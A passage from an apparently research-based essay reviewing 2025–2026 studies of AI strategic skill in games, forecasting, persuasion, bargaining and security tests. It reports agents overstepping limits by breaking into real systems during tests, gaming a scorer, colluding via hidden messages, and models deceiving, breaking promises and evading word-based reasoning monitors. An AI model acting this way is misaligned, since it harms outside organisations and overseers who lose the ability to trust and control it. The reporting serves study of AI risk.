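
### Alliances and betrayals

Cooperate to Compete, a game based on Risk, puts less weight on calculation and more on bargaining. Four players fight over 12 territories, ten of which form four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control two regions at opposite corners of the board. Players can see only their own territories and those next to them. On each turn a player places new troops and may attack neighbours, with dice deciding the battles. The player may also send troops to help an opponent, and may open one private negotiation of up to eight messages. As in Diplomacy, agreements aren't binding.

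*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a player called Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, then formed alliances with both Blue and Green. On turn 6 Yellow betrayed Green by talking Blue into attacking. When Blue later turned on Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, renewed the alliance and kept accepting Blue's help. On turn 17 Yellow attacked Blue and won.

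The researchers recruited 40 students and staff at their university, who played 82 games in all. Each game had one person and three models, drawn from six that ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 down to the much weaker GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers then replayed the same 82 starting positions with models in all four seats. With four players, an equal share of the wins would be 25%.

| Player in the person's seat | Games won |
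|---|---|
| People | 41.5% |
| Models drawn at random from the six | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% |

People were clearly better than the average model, but the difference between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro is too small to be meaningful. With only 82 games, the true human win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 52%. The table also doesn't show how the two would do against each other, since both mostly earned their wins against a mixture of stronger and weaker models. The results do suggest that one of the best models of early 2026 was about as good at this game as university students and staff who had just learned it.

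People accepted the first offer in 56.3% of their deals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 79.8%. People promised to send troops in roughly one deal in 16, while Gemini averaged about one such promise for every two deals. People kept 65.4% of their agreements, compared with 77.7% for Gemini. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which may make them soft negotiators.

O'Neill and colleagues then tried to make the models tougher negotiators by giving them extra instructions, using 162 starting positions and only models as opponents. Telling a model to deceive when necessary raised the share of its negotiations that contained a deceptive message from 21.1% to 83.0%, and its win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. Two other instructions, to bargain harder and to ask for more troops, each raised the win rate to 30.9%. Most of the gain from deception may therefore have come from the model being less generous.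 The opponents also accepted offers readily. People haggle more and might have been harder to fool.

Still, the experiment shows that a sentence or two of instruction can make a model considerably more effective against opponents, so a model may be able to do more for someone who wants it to win than its ordinary behaviour suggests.

Models have done worse against people in a team combat game. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) tested an agent in which a language model made the plans and a program trained by reinforcement learning carried them out. The agent lost most of its 90 rounds against human teams, winning 25.6%. A program trained by reinforcement learning without the language model won only 1.1%, so the planning seems to have helped.

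### Guessing what others will choose

Colonel Blotto is a much simpler game with no talking. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states without seeing the other's choice. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match.

No plan beats every other, so a player has to guess what the rest of the field will do. A player who expects opponents to choose the obvious plan, an even split with 11 trips in eight states and 12 in the ninth, can give up a few states and win the rest. The entry that won the first two of the three tournaments allotted 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips. Against the even split, it loses four states but wins five, and therefore the match. Its small allocations can also win states, since 3 trips are enough wherever the opponent has put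 2 or fewer.

Just over 200 people entered each of three tournaments in autumn 2025. The first was for people only. The second added one entry from each of several popular models, and the third had 207 entries from people and 207 from models. Every entry played every other entry in its tournament. People took all of the top ten places in both tournaments that included models.

The models' entries were more predictable than people's. In the third tournament, 27.1% of the models' entries were close to the even split, compared with 6.8% of people's. Nearly 43% of the numbers the models chose ended in 1, probably because dividing 100 trips evenly among nine states gives about 11 each. About half of the people, but fewer than a fifth of the models, concentrated on five states, the pattern that worked best overall. Dagaev and colleagues found that people barely changed their entries when models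 joined, so they did not win by studying the machines.

The top ten overstates how well people did in general. Each match is worth one point, so the averages for the third tournament can be calculated from the published scores. Human entries averaged about 238 points out of a possible 413, and models' entries about 175, though the 26 models included some very small ones. Entries from GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged between 277 and 294, well above the human average, while the winning human entry scored 357. These three models had only 28 entries between them, which gave them fewer chances of an exceptional one.

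In late 2025, the best models could outguess a typical volunteer at this game, but not the best of the 200 volunteers. Neither the models nor the volunteers had a chance to learn from their mistakes. A newer model that could run programs might do much better by simulating thousands of possible opponents before choosing.

### Forecasting contests

Outmanoeuvring someone often depends on predicting events better than they do. Forecasting contests test this directly, and they include much stronger human opponents than students learning a board game. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest, held on the forecasting site Metaculus, is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

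Winning a cup takes some luck, so comparing teams is more informative. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question more than a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that the professionals led by 20 points.

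This is the clearest case so far of AI catching up with skilled people at prediction, which strategy depends on. The bots caught up in about a year, and they couldn't have looked up the answers because the events hadn't happened yet. The tie might also mean that both teams are approaching the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case neither will pull far ahead.

Forecasting leaves out the opponent's reaction, however, since a forecast about next month's inflation doesn't usually change inflation.

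### Poker against a superhuman program

Poker is a standard test for imperfect-information games, in which players cannot see everything. Two players each hold two private cards, share up to five face-up cards, and bet on who has the better hand. Programs built only for poker have been better than top professionals for years. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (March 2026), Provost, Ilenic and colleagues had general-purpose models play 5,000 hands each against one of these programs, and adjusted the results for luck.

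The losses were measured in big blinds. A big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing any shared cards. For comparison, a strong professional usually wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against ordinary opponents.

| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (highest reasoning setting) | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 |
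| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | 65 |
| GPT-4 | 136 |

GPT-4, from 2023, would have lost less by folding every hand. OpenAI's models improved greatly in under three years, but every model tested still lost. None of them played people, so the table can't show whether they would beat a good amateur.

Some errors were surprisingly basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they shared a suit. It also re-raised only when it had one of the very best hands, so an alert opponent would know when to fold.

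Provost and colleagues distinguish mistakes that lose even to an equilibrium player, whose strategy no opponent can exploit, from mistakes that lose only to an opponent who notices and exploits them. In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play means choosing each option at random a third of the time. Always choosing rock breaks even on average against someone who plays this way, but loses every time to someone who notices the habit. The poker program plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponent, so the benchmark counts only the first kind of mistake. A good human player would look for habits, and could win more from a predictable model than the table shows.

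The models had no access to tools, whereas an agent could consult a poker program. But an agent could do this only in contests where a strong program already exists, as it does for poker but not for boardroom politics.

### Card games nobody has played before

A model may have read thousands of pages about poker. To rule out memorised advice, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that invents two-player betting games in *GENSTRAT*. One game uses eight cards, the tens, jacks, queens and kings of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and puts three of the chips into the pot at the start. Between two rounds of betting, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its cards, plus three for a pair of jacks and minus three for every king.

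Twelve models played 50 such games against each other, in more than 40,000 matches. The study first appeared in May 2026, and the researchers later added three models from that autumn, making it one of the few contests to include recent systems. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was too small to be certain. Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly behind them.

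Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate equilibrium play for 27 of the games. In those games, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions lost nothing against equilibrium play. Across the five strongest models tested, the share of such decisions fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest third. However, only two of the 16 hardest games were small enough to score this way, and the models differed most on the hardest games.

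A move that loses nothing can still be part of a predictable pattern, like always choosing rock. The strongest models almost always made the same choice in the same situation. The researchers estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this, although they assume that the model's other moves follow an equilibrium strategy.

The models were weaker at using knowledge about their particular opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues had another model score how much of the players' written reasoning was about the opponent, the hidden cards and the later stages of the game. Reasoning about hidden cards and later stages was associated with larger winnings in the games where these mattered most, but reasoning about the opponent was not, even in the games where the opponent's identity mattered most.

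The format explains part of this. Every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had hardly any evidence about the other player. In a separate experiment, the researchers sometimes gave models the full strategy of a programmed opponent. On a scale from the worst possible response to the best, GPT-5.4 scored about 100% when given the strategy and 81% when it was hidden, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 100% and 71%.

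Models of that generation could thus exploit an opponent almost perfectly once they knew how the opponent played. Learning how the opponent plays is the harder part of most contests with people, and single deals can't test it. A long series of games against the same people, with models that remember earlier games, would show whether the models can learn an opponent's habits before the opponent learns theirs.

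### Good at one game, bad at another

The same models did not win at every game in Google's Game Arena, a public competition for AI models, which suggests that strategy is not a single skill. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models of February 2026 play each other at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. To reduce the effect of luck at poker, every pair of models played each set of deals twice, swapping cards the second time. The table gives chess results as Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven.

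| Model | Chess rating | Big blinds won per 100 hands of poker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost money at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5 played chess very badly but made a profit at poker. This is a reason not to read too much into the high correlations between written tests. Shadarevian and colleagues, by contrast, found that models ranked almost the same in a board game, a market and a negotiation as they did in betting games. But their ten models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes rankings more likely to agree, and the same program had generated all the games.

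In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. They eliminate the others at night, and by day everyone argues over whom to vote out. Google DeepMind's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and its smaller relative Gemini 3 Flash did best, both as werewolves and as villagers, and could, for instance, spot players whose votes didn't match their public claims. All the players were models, so skill at fooling them might not carry over to people.

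Small models are much less consistent. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten mostly small models on 22 social games. The weakest overall, Qwen3-1.7B, came first in three of them. Half of the models gave away the secret their side was supposed to protect, and GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the bargaining offers that gave it less than half.

### From reading an opponent to acting on it

To play well against someone, a model has to notice what they do, work out what it implies and choose a move accordingly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines where this process fails in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

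Researchers trained simple statistical tools, called probes, to read facts the models couldn't see directly, such as an opponent's card, from the numbers inside each model just before it moved. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the guesses the models gave when asked. The models therefore contained better information than their answers showed, though it became less reliable in long games. They also used it poorly. In about 95% of games, the best move based on the probes' findings would have earned more than the move the model made.

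Adding the probes' findings to the prompt did not consistently help the models. But at least one game required them to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so reasoning models may be better at turning a correct guess into a good move. The models tested were also much smaller than the leading ones, whose companies don't let outsiders examine their internal numbers.

Training can improve some of these skills. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, used reinforcement learning on small models in hidden-role games like Werewolf. Rewarding only wins worked badly. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to 0.88 and then fell to 0.38, probably because a win depends on so many other players that it is weak evidence of whether any one remark helped.

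Rewarding correct guesses about who was on which side worked better, raising one model's accuracy from about 55% to 78% in a game called Avalon. A clear winner is thus not always enough to train strategy, but developers can sometimes find a smaller part of the task with answers they can check. Guessing players' hidden loyalties is one such part, at least in a game that reveals them at the end.

### Broken promises

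Bargaining also depends on whether the other side will do what it says. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did what they said they would in six classic games. In one, several people fish in the same lake, and the fish stock collapses if the total catch is too high. The model receives every player's public announcement, including its own, then privately chooses what to do.

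On average, the models departed from what they had announced in 56.6% of cases. Most of these departures benefited the model that made them, but some did the group no harm. For example, one game involves a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half the group turn up. If too many people have announced that they will go, someone who stays at home instead does not harm the others.

The experimenters also assigned the promises, so the models hadn't chosen to make them. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break one it had made itself. This doesn't necessarily follow, because people also feel less bound by promises that others make for them. In Cooperate to Compete, where players made their own agreements, the models kept about 70% of them, slightly more than people did. The experiment with assigned promises therefore doesn't show that models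 are less trustworthy than people.

The models' written reasoning may be a greater concern. Another model read the reasoning behind more than 20,000 broken promises, and for most of the nine models it usually found no acknowledgement that a promise was being broken. Monitoring that reasoning for words such as "lie" or "betray" would have missed most of these cases.

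## Experiments on conversation and persuasion

Step 3 of the argument is that models already converse with people and read them well enough to carry out a plan. The evidence from games is mixed. CICERO, for example, won at Diplomacy but persuaded people about half as often as human players did. Conversation experiments test what a model can do with words alone.

### Passing for a person

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. This three-party game is harder for the machine than a one-on-one chat, because the judge can compare it directly with a real human.

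*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 such games, each up to five minutes long, between students or online workers and several AI systems. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, well above the 50% that guessing would produce. Llama 3.1 reached 56%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23%.

Both successful models had instructions to play a quiet 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly writes fewer than five words at a time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed only to convince the judge that it was human, its success rate fell to 36%. Much of its success therefore depended on a style that people had designed for it. Jones and Bergen answer that developers could train a model to behave this way without instructions. They add that style alone can't explain the result,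 since the machine has to seem more human than an actual person.

The judges did not challenge the systems very hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most effective approaches were to say something bizarre or to try a known trick for making a model ignore its instructions, but few judges did either. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

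A model that passes the test can be mistaken for a human stranger in a short text chat. This counts as outmanoeuvring someone, because the judges were trying not to be fooled, but they had five minutes and nothing to lose. By contrast, a bank clerk who doubts a caller can hang up and ring the customer's usual number. Recent progress in reasoning also does not explain the result, because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model.

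### Working out what others believe

Psychologists test theory of mind by asking questions about what characters in a story will do. In one story, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. The correct prediction is that she will look in the basket when she returns, because she doesn't know the marble has moved. Children usually begin to get such questions right at about age four.

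Most models from 2023 did worse than children aged 7 to 10 on a set of these tests. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as or better than people on tests of understanding false beliefs, hints and misdirection, though it had trouble recognising when someone had been accidentally tactless.

A right answer about Sally doesn't prove much, however. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a model can reach it with just the rule "people look for things where they last saw them". Suppose the box is made of glass and Sally can see the marble as she walks in. She will go to the box, but a model that relies on the rule will still predict that she goes to the basket. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that changes this small could make GPT-3 fail tests it had passed.

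De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new altered stories in case Ullman's had been in the training data, and found that reasoning models handled the changes more consistently. They think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, rather than gaining a new way of thinking about minds. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 and similar models generally did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts, although R1 did much better on one test when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options.

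Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked inside a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, as it answered false-belief questions. Some of its components tracked whether a description still matched the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared in questions about photographs, which don't involve beliefs. For example, a photo taken before someone moved a marble out of a basket still shows the marble there. The model may therefore keep track of beliefs partly as it keeps track of any out-of-date record, although Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs. This mildly supports step 2, because the model seems to use a general skill for a social task.

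### Persuading without asking

Stories like Sally's give the model all the information it needs. In a negotiation, it would have to find out for itself what the other side knows and wants. Moore and colleagues tested this with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Nine facts describe the proposals, and the target doesn't know four of them. If the target learns only two particular facts, it will switch to the persuader's choice, but if it learns everything, it will prefer a different proposal. The persuader therefore has to ask questions first, then reveal the right facts and withhold the rest.

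In half the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. The target was a program that followed its assigned values exactly, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person with their own opinions. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | shown | 65% | 22% |
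| Program | hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person in a role | shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person in a role | hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with own opinions | shown | 94% | 54% |
| Person with own opinions | hidden | 43% | 37% |

When o3 had to find out the program's information and preferences, it did no better than a persuader that revealed facts at random. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. When the targets were people playing a role, it asked even fewer questions, less than one every two games, but did at least as well as the human persuaders.

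The human targets made this easier by volunteering information that the program would not have revealed. They could also go along with the persuader when doing so did them no harm. They never chose a worse option for themselves than the program would have, and they chose a better one about a fifth of the time. Some of o3's victories therefore benefited both sides, so they were not cases of outmanoeuvring.

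The samples were small (the 94% comes from 18 games), and when the information was hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders could be due to chance. o3 was also released in April 2025, and newer models might ask better questions, since they do well at ARC-AGI-3, where players must also discover what they need to know.

*PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on 200 real discussions from a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The best model was slightly better than the best human participant at picking which of two replies had worked, but worse at predicting what the poster would believe, feel or intend afterwards. Only three people took part, and the best of them got 15 out of 20 on the first task, so neither difference means much. Switching on reasoning in the Qwen models had mixed effects. The replies that worked were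 on average 56% longer than those that didn't.

### Models against paid persuaders

Early comparisons set models against people who had little reason to try hard. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, when given personal details about its opponent, was more likely than a human debater to increase the opponent's agreement with its position. But the human debaters were not paid extra for persuading their opponents.

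In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 people. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The researchers paid the quiz takers and the human persuaders according to their results.

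People working alone got 70% right. Honest persuasion raised their accuracy to 82% when it came from Claude and 78% when it came from a human. Deceptive persuasion lowered it to 55% and 62%, respectively. Claude was more effective than humans in both directions, though people still resisted most of its attempts to mislead them. A second model, DeepSeek v3, beat human persuaders only at deception.

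Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later question. When quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice less often afterwards (61% of the time, down from 73%). The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. A model that deceives people may therefore lose their trust quickly.

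*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against the strongest human opponents so far, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or one of several leading models. The table gives the change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

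| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the average AI. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

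### What makes a model persuasive

In these conversations the AI replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

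Typing speed looks more like a resource than a skill, but tying with some of the best debaters in the world takes considerable skill, and the AI did so even when slowed down.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that compared ways of making a model more persuasive. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

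| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the draft reply most likely to persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |

In the second method, the researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. People's reports of how far they have changed their minds can thus be used to improve AI persuasion, while long-range strategy has no comparable measure of success. The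 small model can run on a laptop, so a fraudster wouldn't need a leading company's cooperation.

Giving the model personal information about people made it only slightly more persuasive. This is surprising after the GPT-4 debates, and it counts against the common fear of AI that tailors its arguments to each person's weaknesses. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values, or to encourage them to talk about their own experience, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

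Better reasoning doesn't seem to have been the main cause either. In the 2025 experiment, the most persuasive standard model was the newer GPT-4o, which wasn't a reasoning model and beat others that were probably much larger. Neither experiment compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off, so reasoning may still help. Liu and colleagues suspected that confident words such as "completely" and "totally" had helped Claude. But in the contest with debaters, the AI used fewer of these words than people did and still won.

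### The cost in accuracy

Persuasive models produce more false claims. In the 2025 experiment, about 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. When the researchers instructed the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

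The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had lied. People also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from true ones. A listener alone is therefore unlikely to catch a dishonest persuader, at least within one conversation. The quiz takers did become warier, but they had ten rounds and often knew the answers to the questions.

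### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their name and email address, which requires more of them than agreeing with an opinion. In two experiments, talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

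The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the model to present many facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, adding 16.2 points. A mixture of techniques, including helping people plan what to do and asking for small commitments first, added 23.7. The debaters' defeat in an opinion contest is therefore a poor guide to how well an AI could get people to act.

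The effect on signing was mostly among people who already sympathised with the cause, while the effect on opinions was mostly among those who didn't. Getting supporters to act is useful in politics, but it doesn't require overcoming anyone's resistance.

In the fourth experiment in the contest with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The AI clearly outperformed professionals at their own job, but with at most £1 at stake, it is hard to know what the result implies for someone deciding whether to transfer their savings.

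### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiment, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the 2026 contest, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

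Whether this fading matters depends on how long people need to stay convinced. A fraudster only needs the victim to stay convinced until the money has been transferred. A system trying to persuade people never to switch it off, as Hinton fears, would have to keep them convinced for years. It could keep talking to them, but the experiments haven't tested whether the effects of repeated conversations on one subject accumulate, and Claude's shrinking lead in the quiz suggests that they might not.

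The participants had also agreed to take part and were being paid, which gave them a reason to keep reading. Outside a survey, many people would stop long before they had read 37 claims. The human persuaders were also at some disadvantage, because they didn't know the people they were talking to and couldn't paste in prepared answers. A friend or a family doctor might do much better.

Nobody in these conversations argued the other side, but a manager who hears an impressive case for a large payment will usually ask a colleague before approving it. The colleague could also use a model, and if that model checked claims as fast as the first one made them, it would remove much of the advantage of making many claims. The persuading model could also be manipulated, since people have talked models into bad deals.

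## Incidents and trials outside the laboratory

The most extensive case of people talking a model into bad deals happened at a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In spring 2025 the company let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop, a small fridge with some baskets on top, for about a month. The model was told to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, filled the shelves.

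In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a model ran a shop and lost money. Employees got discount codes by asking for them, and others then used those codes to argue their own prices down. The model gave some goods away and sold metal cubes, an office craze, for less than they had cost. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the model agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

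The employees outwitted the model easily. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. Some of the losses involved no trickery. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the model only promised to keep the request in mind.

The shop did much better in a second phase, according to Anthropic's follow-up report on *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models ran it, could see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop rarely had a week at a loss. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most useful changes.

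A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. A bank's fraud department is hard to fool partly because its staff make different mistakes, and two copies of one model don't offer that protection.

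Simple tricks still worked on the AI shopkeeper. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence to speak for a whole department, and the shopkeeper announced that a man called Mihir had been elected to run the business. Wall Street Journal reporters who later tested the system also found ways to get things free. Because the models, tools and procedures all changed together, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from better reasoning.

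### Agents bargaining for their owners

In December 2025 Anthropic set up a market in which AI agents bargained with each other on behalf of 69 employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent then had $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods such as a snowboard and a broken folding bike. The agents agreed to prices without checking with anyone first.

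Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and only one of them counted. In two versions, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller, weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. Opus sold a broken bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

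The people Haiku represented didn't seem to notice a disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus represent them in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When shown both sets of results without being told which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. If each person had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

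This is some evidence that a better model can take advantage of a weaker one without the loser's owner noticing. It doesn't show a model outwitting a person, since no person took part in the bargaining. The results were hard to compare because each market left people with different goods. Opus is larger than Haiku and better at most things, so its advantage may not have come from reasoning in particular. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference to its prices, although similar instructions had helped models win at Cooperate to Compete.

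### Break-ins during security tests

Testers measure how well a model can hack by asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a practice target. In 2026 several models taking such tests attacked real organisations instead. The table summarises the main cases described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's September assessment, and AISI's *Incident Report*.

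| Tester | Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly an unreleased research model | Broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI noticed and stopped the tests |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | The public repository removed it within an hour |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Anthropic found out in a later review |
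| Anthropic | An unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model stopped when it recognised that the system was real |
| Anthropic | An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic found out seven months later |
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project | People spotted the code and refused it |

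Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The Hugging Face attack was the largest incident. It began with agents stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 used this message board and about 700 joined the attack, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

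Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the tasks. They then considered it a risk that the automatic scorer would check how they had got it. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents already had what they needed and gained nothing from the break-in.

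The AI systems got past the defences of two technology companies and kept going for days, which is more than most human hackers manage. They also badly misjudged the scorer, the only thing they were trying to beat.

Reasoning seems to have contributed. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning effort were behind most of the activity, and that some turned to riskier methods the longer they worked. The number of agents also helped, because hundreds of them could build on each other's discoveries. Anthropic's incidents needed less ingenuity. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models used basic methods and exploited faults such as weak passwords.

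### Misaligned without a plan

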